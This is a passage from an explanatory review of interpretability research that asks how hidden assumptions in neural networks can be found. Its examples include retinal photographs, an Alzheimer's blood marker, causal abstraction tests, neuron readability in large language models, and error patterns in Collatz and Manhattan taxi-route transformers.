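Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the late layers are biased towards safe play and that this bias overrides the look-ahead. When they pushed the activations against this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. This result supports their explanation, but less strongly than it appears to, because most of the answers involve sacrifices and almost any push towards aggressive play might help on this set.

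If this explanation is right, the network has a hidden assumption that a safe move is better than a risky one, even when the risky one seems to win. This would usually be true in the games it was trained on. People who imitated its moves would pick up this caution along with its look-ahead. Learning only the look-ahead could let them solve puzzles that the network gets wrong.

### A patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

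Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina every day, but they had no way to tell a patient's sex from one. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million images could do so with an AUC of 0.97, which means that it had a 97% chance of giving a randomly chosen male eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female eye. Guessing would give 50%. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that the result fascinated many ophthalmologists, but that nobody had yet replicated it.

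Korot and colleagues later reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many images. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network's accuracy was 86.5% on its original source of data and 78.6% on images from elsewhere. Real differences between male and female eyes therefore seem to account for much of its success, though some of what it learned may have been specific to the original images. (Other medical networks have relied on cues that had nothing to do with the patient's body.)

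*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step attempt to turn such a network into something doctors could learn from.

1. They trained a network on about 3,300 images of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on new images from one source and 0.73 on new images from another.
2. They made maps of the regions that most affected its answers, and altered photographs to look more male or more female to the network. The altered images suggested that men have more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these impressions they wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses.
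3. They measured 100 other images, and nine of the hypotheses held.
4. They tested those nine on 400 more images, and five held again.

The confirmed differences are that male eyes have longer vessels, more branches, more nodes (points where vessels branch or end), more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. The last step ruled out some differences that had looked convincing. For example, the size of the optic disc differed between the sexes by 0.71 standard deviations in the 100 images, but by only 0.12 in the 400.

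Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the male eye in each. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and judged 100 pairs again.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
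| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterwards, both did about as well as the network had on its harder set of images. The scores can be compared because the percentage of pairs judged correctly is directly comparable to an AUC. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. The improvement in both groups is much stronger statistical evidence of learning than the chess study could provide.

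It is less clear what the participants learned. The differences between the sexes are small, and the two groups overlap heavily. The clearest of the five differences was in the number of nodes, which averaged 349 in men and 333 in women, with a standard deviation of over 50 in each group. Someone who counted the nodes perfectly but used no other cue would pick the male eye only about 58% of the time. The participants must have combined several cues or picked up others during the practice with feedback. A group that practised without hearing about the five differences would have helped to separate these explanations.

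Delavari and colleagues also checked the five differences against the patients' sex, not against the network's answers, so they did not establish that the network uses them. The similar scores do not show that it does, because two different procedures can be right equally often. Comparing mistakes would be a better test, since people who had learned the network's procedure should tend to misjudge the same eyes as the network.

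The much more accurate networks remain unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind their predictions as elusive, even with maps of the important regions. A map can show that the optic disc matters, but not whether the network uses its size, colour or edge. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) faced the same limit in a follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. In eyes damaged by diabetes, the maps highlighted the centre of the retina for women, and the optic disc and outer vessels for men. They suggest that the disease may progress differently in the two sexes, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

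### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a similar attempt in biology. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an analysis of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA, including data on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. With an added classifier, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

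Goodfire's researchers expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that the model's activations encoded both the methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse dictionary and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length, so the main signal was length rather than methylation.

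In Pleiades's activations, the fragment lengths lay along a smooth U-shaped curve, much like the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The curve had a distinctive shape near 167 base pairs, the usual length of DNA wound around a single nucleosome (the protein spool that packages DNA), so Pleiades seems to represent some biologically important lengths differently from others.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, they selected 11 that were consistently useful in the original group and combined them in a simple formula. They then tried this formula, and similar ones based on other signals, on 25 people from a different study.

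| Signals used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Independent data therefore support the marker, but only weakly. The lower end of the interval for fragment length is only slightly above chance, and the interval overlaps widely with the one for methylation, so 25 people are too few to show that length is the better signal. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the final classifier did no better than chance (0.51), which suggests that it does not detect just any brain disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind, which is a strong claim for a pilot study. It reported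 that validation in larger groups was under way.

Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. An artefact peculiar to the original study would probably not have carried over to the second, where samples may have been collected and sequenced differently. But an artefact could occur in both if, for example, patients and healthy volunteers usually gave blood in different settings. Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis shows what drives the model's predictions, but not whether this is biology or an accident of data collection.

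The evidence that the network relies on the extracted cue is stronger here than in the retina study, because the researchers traced the cue from the activations to the diagnosis. They did not work out how Pleiades and its classifier combine millions of fragments into one answer. The simple formula is a new procedure that people built around the same cue, and it could be right or wrong about different patients than the network is.

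## How far explanations of a network's insides can be trusted

Goodfire's study of Pleiades identified a cue that the network uses, but not the steps from the cue to a diagnosis. When an explanation states the steps, researchers need a way to check that the network follows them. They also need to know how much of the network the explanation covers, because a false assumption may lie in the part it leaves out.

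### Testing an explanation by swapping values

Causal abstraction extends patching from single activations to whole explanations. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and link each of its intermediate values to some of the network's activations. They run the network on one input, replace the activations linked to one value with those from a second input, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. If the explanation is right, the network and the algorithm should still give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the two outputs match.

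Consider a network that should answer 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1 (the logical operation XOR). It has two neurons, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "a and b", and the network answers 1 when "or" is true and "and" is false. A rival explanation is that h₁ alone gives the answer, since it equals 1 exactly when the answer is 1, and h₂ does nothing. Both explanations fit all four inputs. One test that separates them is to run the network on (1, 1) but replace h₁ with its value on (0, 1), which is 1. The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The or/and explanation predicts this because "and" is still true, while the rival predicts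 1. The or/and explanation also correctly predicts the result of every other possible swap.

Replacing both neurons' values at once with their values from another input always changes the network's answer to the one for that input. This result also supports the claim that the two neurons together hold the answer and the network just outputs it. That claim is true, but it leaves out how the network gets the answer.

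### More than one explanation can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They trained small networks on simple logical operations so that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in both directions that researchers normally use. They started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate values. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly, each in several different places in the same network. They also started from the network and looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network. Many did so with no errors, and there were several consistent ways to match each circuit's neurons to logical operations.

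XOR has only four inputs, so it allows few distinct swaps. A task like addition modulo 113 has 12,769 inputs and rules out far more explanations. But a larger network also has many more groups of neurons in which a researcher might find a match, so it is unclear which effect is larger in practice.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This standard works for many purposes, but it is risky for someone looking for hidden assumptions, because two explanations can agree on every input researchers tried and disagree on unusual ones. With a single circle, for example, the Clock and the Pizza disagree on numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. Another reply is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

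### Maps that do the work themselves

The swapping test also depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the original input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's step itself, and choose new activations that lead to the required output, so the network contributes almost nothing to the match.

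In experiments, untrained networks with random weights scored highly on interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how well a network's internals match a proposed algorithm. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With flexible maps between network and algorithm, the untrained networks reached an accuracy of over 80% on this measure. Another task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Language models with random weights reached 100% on the same measure. So a perfect score does not show that a network uses an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

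The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which read each value from a weighted sum of activations. The proof does not apply to these maps. But networks do not always store information in a form that linear maps capture well. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, stores its character count along a curve.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a direction in a model's activations need not stand for one concept. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If each direction stood for one concept, adding more of a vector should only strengthen its effect. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but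 together steered it towards an unrelated one. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, the results show that models can treat directions non-linearly, but do not show that they usually do.

Researchers must therefore choose between simple maps, which may miss what a network does, and flexible ones, which may find procedures the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, but one of their findings suggests a partial answer. As a language model was trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A researcher could report how simple a map can be before the score falls, and compare this with the result for the same network before training.

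Other methods have also produced plausible results on random networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested maps of the image regions that most affect a network's answer by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some kinds of map changed as they should, while others hardly changed. The maps that hardly changed could not have been showing what the network had learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) trained sparse dictionaries on language models with random weights. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.

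Some of these features may still be real, because a random network passes along information about the words it reads. A feature may reliably detect a word even though the network does nothing useful with it. The score measures how well someone can describe when a feature is active, not what the network does with it. Random networks are most useful as a comparison. The probe for future moves in Leela's chess network was convincing partly because it did much worse on a random network.

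### Two readings of group multiplication

In 2023, two teams inferred different algorithms from small networks that had learned the same kind of task. In one version of the task, the network is given two rearrangements of five cards, a and b, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing b and then a. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. The simplest suitable matrix has five rows and five columns, with a 1 in row i and column j if card j moves to place i, and 0 otherwise. If M(a) is the matrix for a, the score for a possible answer c is

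trace(M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. With these matrices, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started after someone does b, then a, and then undoes c. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, because if four cards are back in place the fifth must be too. The Clock is a special case of this method in which the matrices are rotations.

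In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset contains all the rearrangements that move card 2 to place 4. To decide whether the combined rearrangement belongs to it, a network needs only the place where *b* puts card 2 and the place from which *a* moves a card to place 4. If these are the same place, the combined rearrangement is in the coset. Enough checks of this kind leave only one possible answer, and the network never has to multiply matrices.

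The two readings are hard to tell apart from the weights because the rearrangements that move card 2 to place 4 are exactly those whose matrix has a 1 in row 4 and column 2. If a neuron's weights follow that entry, one team sees part of a matrix and the other sees a coset detector, so finding more such neurons would not settle which team was right.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues took up the dispute and found structure in the weights that neither team had described and that accounts for parts of both readings. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network with less computation than trying every pair. A vague or mistaken explanation gives a weak guarantee or none. For networks trained on five items, the proof ran about three times faster than trying every pair and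 guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of those networks. The two earlier explanations, used alone, gave no useful guarantee.

Both teams' explanations were therefore partly right but incomplete. The later explanation is better supported, but it does not give a strong guarantee for the other 55% of networks. Proofs are a stricter test than swapping because they cover every input, but for the same reason they are practical only for small networks.

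### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers disagree about which units an explanation of a large language model should use. The argument against using single neurons is based on superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition requires more features than the activations have dimensions, which is different from a neuron responding to several things.

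Suppose one feature sets two neurons to (1, 1) and another sets them to (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but half the sum of the neurons' values gives the first feature exactly, and half their difference gives the second. Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions. Three features, for instance, could share these two dimensions as directions 120° apart. Reading one feature would then also pick up −0.5 times the value of any other active feature. This interference causes little error if features rarely occur together and a later step sets negative values to zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements when features are rare.

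In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that researchers had been too quick to see superposition in larger networks. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the two directions of each neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

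Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and come to detect related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), the essay also reports that sparse dictionaries mostly found copies of existing neurons.

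The 90% figure depends on what counts as one function. A neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, weakly, to MAGA hats could count as having one function or two related ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and almost left the figure out.

Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the reactions that MIT Technology Review gathered:

- Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
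- Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) as an interpretability researcher and said the field's successes were growing quickly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

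Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name. Judging by ARC's work, Hilton's standard is closer to whether someone can deduce the model's behaviour from its weights. ARC could describe five of the 16 neurons in its 432-weight network but still could not deduce the network's accuracy.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting superposition in the list of numbers that a model carries from layer to layer for each token, but not in the neurons. Information has to be compressed more in the list than in the neurons, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, a person could read single neurons but would still have trouble following the signals between them.

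### What the technical tests found

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) supplied the technical evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons (the experts) and skips the rest. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%.

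They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and tested the descriptions in several ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Remove the neuron and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

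The last two results are more impressive than the 95%, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, both for passages where it is active and for those where it isn't. In 1,000 ordinary passages, those predictions would include about 50 false alarms and one correct detection. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have several meanings. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

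These results came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the sparsity result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token while allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply.

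| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original 7.8% also leaves out a "shared" expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are included, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept about 18% of its active neurons under the rule that Tigges and colleagues used. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already sorted the tokens. The study shows that explaining everything a large model does with one token would require accounting for a great many neurons, however readable each one is. It did not test whether 90% of neuron poles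 have one main function.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. For questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. This is better evidence of a procedure than a list of labels for individual neurons, because it connects the neurons to one another and to the output.

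*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons explained AlexNet, an older image network, less well than combinations of neurons did. This result may be specific to older networks, so it does not contradict Cammarata's argument that newer designs are easier to read.

### From a neuron's label to what the network assumes

Even a label that perfectly describes when a neuron is active does not show how the network uses that neuron. Suppose a neuron in the network that reads invoice dates is labeled "active on the first number in a date". The label would be right for every European and American invoice, so it would pass any test of when the neuron is active. The false assumption is in how later layers use the neuron's output: they treat the number as the day, even on American invoices, where it is the month.

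*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John". The neuron seems to have unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but it adds the same name each time. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

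Knowing each neuron's inputs and contribution is a large part of knowing the procedure, but the connections between neurons can still mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how, in a one-layer model, two readable features can be strongly connected even though they are never active together in the data. Someone reading the weights would take the connection for part of the procedure, although the model never uses it on ordinary text.

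Such a connection could also be a hidden assumption. It is harmless only if the two features never occur together, and an unusual input might activate both. Turner and colleagues do not report a failure of this kind, but the effect of "@@" on Claude's line breaks was similar in that characters that almost never appear in prose set off a mechanism that normally handles something else.

Tests on ordinary text are unlikely to find these cases, since the assumption holds there. testingthewaters asks what text Tigges and colleagues used, and proposes testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on newly invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Under the proposed standard, a description should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

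## Reading false assumptions from a model's errors

Researchers can sometimes infer a model's procedure from the questions it gets wrong and the wrong answers it gives, without looking inside it. Teachers do the same with children's arithmetic. A child who writes 52 − 38 = 26 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and a few more subtractions would confirm it. The hidden assumption in that procedure is that no digit of the second number is larger than the one above it.

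### A calculation with two loops

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied the errors of small transformers that had learned part of the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, n/2 comes after an even number n, and (3n + 1)/2 comes after an odd one. The models had to jump from one odd number to a later one, which Charton and Narayanan call a long Collatz step. The calculation has two loops:

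1. While n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2.
2. While n is even, replace it with n/2.

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. If the first loop runs u times and the second runs d times, the answer is

((3/2)ᵘ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵈ.

The formula is easy to apply once u and d are known, but finding them is harder. Both depend on how n ends in binary. The value of u is the number of 1s at the end, so 7, which is 111 in binary, has u = 3. Charton and Narayanan proved a more complicated rule for d, which is 1 for 7. Long loops are rare, because a random odd number has a particular pair of loop lengths u and d with probability 1/2ᵘ⁺ᵈ. For example, a quarter of odd numbers have u = d = 1.

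Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, each on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Each model read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. The number 53, for example, is 110101 in base 2 but has only two digits, 1 and 26, in base 27. On 100,000 new numbers, the base-24 and base-32 models got 99.7% right, while the base-3 model got 25%.

The accuracies clustered around a few values, and the models passed through the same values during training. The base-15 and base-17 models succeeded and failed on the same numbers 98% of the time. This suggested that the failures were related to the Collatz step, not the digits. Charton and Narayanan therefore grouped the test numbers by their remainders after division by powers of two, or equivalently by their final binary digits. Each model got over 95% right in some groups and under 1% in the others, and the groups matched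 particular loop lengths.

| Base | Accuracy | Loop lengths (u, d) that the model handles | Share of odd numbers with these lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.8% | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 11 | 37.3% | (1, 1), (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| 5 | 55.4% | (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.3% |
| 27 | 71.4% | All of those and (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% |

### Stopping the loops too early

A right answer is always odd, because the second loop runs until it reaches an odd number. But 88% of the base-27 model's wrong answers were even, compared with about half if it had guessed at random. When Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one, the result was exactly a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8, for 76% of this model's errors. The share was between 66% and 80% in every other odd base except 3 and 11. In these errors, the models had done the right calculation but had not halved enough times.

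The base-27 model halved at most three times when u was 1, at most twice when u was 2, and only once when u was 3 or 4. If a number needed more halvings, the model nearly always stopped at the limit for that value of u.

The number 53 illustrates the rule, although Charton and Narayanan do not report any model's answer for it. Since 53 is odd, it becomes (159 + 1)/2 = 80, which is even, so u is 1. Four halvings then give 40, 20, 10 and the right answer, 5. A model limited to three halvings would stop at 10, which is twice the right answer. For 21, which needs five halvings to get from 32 to 1, the same model would answer 4.

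The errors are less regular in even bases. There, every odd number ends in an odd digit, and the models learned to end their answers in one. When a model halves too few times, the result should be even, but the model writes an odd number close to it. These answers, including some that lack their last digit or two, are wrong by a factor close to a power of two and make up 81% of the errors in base 26.

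Most of the remaining errors occur when the first loop is too long for the model. It then usually answers as if u were the largest value it had learned and d were 1. Charton and Narayanan find that in over 90% of all failures, the model does the arithmetic correctly but uses the wrong loop lengths. The models' hidden assumption is that neither loop runs longer than a learned maximum.

In base 27, the assumption fails for more than a quarter of random odd numbers, so it is easy to notice. It is much harder to notice in the most accurate models, which made only 243 errors (base 24) and 265 errors (base 32) on the 100,000 test numbers. The base-32 model was wrong on every test number for which u was 10 or more, which are the numbers one less than a multiple of 1,024. Only one random odd number in 512 is of this kind. Although the model is 99.7% accurate overall, someone who used it only on these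 numbers should expect no right answers.

The power-of-two rule does not describe these two models' errors. Most of their wrong answers are close to the right answer, and in base 32, 93% of the wrong answers are within 1% of it. The errors therefore show where the procedure fails, but not much about what the model does there.

Training on more numbers with long first loops does not reliably help. When Charton and Narayanan made every value of u from 1 to 16 equally common, accuracy in base 24 rose from 99.7% to 100% after rounding. But in base 32 it fell from 99.8% to 93.9%, and the models in odd bases got almost nothing right. They seem to need the natural mixture, in which short loops are most common, to learn anything.

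The models' errors reveal which function they compute, but not the whole procedure behind it. Charton and Narayanan write that their observations give a full account of the algorithms the models learned, and the account does predict nearly all the answers. But it doesn't explain how a model that works in base 27 finds out how a number ends in binary, an important step that nobody understands, including the people who trained the models. They suspected that the models first convert their input to binary, so they trained other models only to convert numbers between bases. Just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all on easy pairs such as base 4 to base 2, and most of the rest scored below 0.2%.

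The same approach had worked before on a simpler task. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. A model working in base 10 got 85% of random pairs right. It gave the same answer for nearly all pairs with the same greatest common divisor, and that answer was the largest factor of the divisor that is a product of 2s and 5s. If the greatest common divisor was 15, for example, the model answered 5. Its hidden assumption was that the two numbers have no common prime factors other than 2 and 5.

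A model trained to find greatest common divisors in base 31 gave only two answers, 1 and 31, but was right 61% of the time, because a fraction of about 6/π² of random pairs have no common factor above 1. When Charton trained models on data in which every greatest common divisor appeared equally often, their answers no longer fully followed such rules, so errors are not always this easy to interpret, even in arithmetic.

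### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In arithmetic, an error is easy to recognise because a computer can calculate the right answer. Other tasks have many acceptable answers, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW", and the models learned to predict the next direction. The three sets of training routes were the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" shortest routes), and random walks through the city.

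The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their preferred next turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why legal next moves are weak evidence. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move over 99% of the time, because a column is seldom full. The program uses no information about the board, but one has to watch it for a long time to notice.

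They therefore tested whole sequences of moves, in two ways.

- **Same place.** They took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. Whatever the taxi can legally do after one route, it can also do after the other. They checked whether the model accepted the same continuations in both cases, where accepting means giving every turn a probability above 1%.
- **Different places.** They took routes to two different intersections or with different destinations, and checked whether the model recognised the continuations that are legal in one case but not in the other.

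They also tested the models with detours, by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Same-place score | Real differences recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

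The first row suggests that the model assumed a taxi is always on a shortest route to its destination. This was always true in its training data, but often false after a detour. The training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would contain one. Almost a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. The model trained on random walks, which contained many odd turns, handled detours much better.

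Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on random legal games kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert examples seem to be a poor way to teach a model the rules, perhaps because experts avoid many of the situations where the rules matter.

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map was incoherent, with streets labeled north-west that ran east and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the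 map of the city.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection from one layer's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, they could also predict which intersection the taxi would reach after a given turn.

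To find out whether the model uses this information, they edited its activations, subtracting the pattern for the current intersection and adding the pattern for another one a single move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the move that would be right from the new intersection. They also found a "compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

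Beckmann and colleagues conclude that this model has learned a good map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations, so they overlap, an example of superposition. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger, and the model may make a turn that is legal only at the wrong one. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

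The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% of positions on routes like those used to reconstruct the map. The model's hidden assumption is roughly that a taxi that has already made many moves is close to its destination.

This also changes what the same-place test means. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations identified the same, correct intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model got lost later, during the continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

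The comparison with random errors does not settle the matter either. It shows that the model's mistakes were not random, but a driver with the right map who is wrong about where he is on it also makes non-random mistakes.

The new explanation is probably incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the right intersection, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the same-place score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Vafa and colleagues also got incoherent maps when they chose trips the same way as in training, which should make the difficult positions rarer. The other two models do seem to have poor maps, so two models can fail the same test for different reasons. The current intersection could be reliably identified for only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes, and for 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest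 routes.

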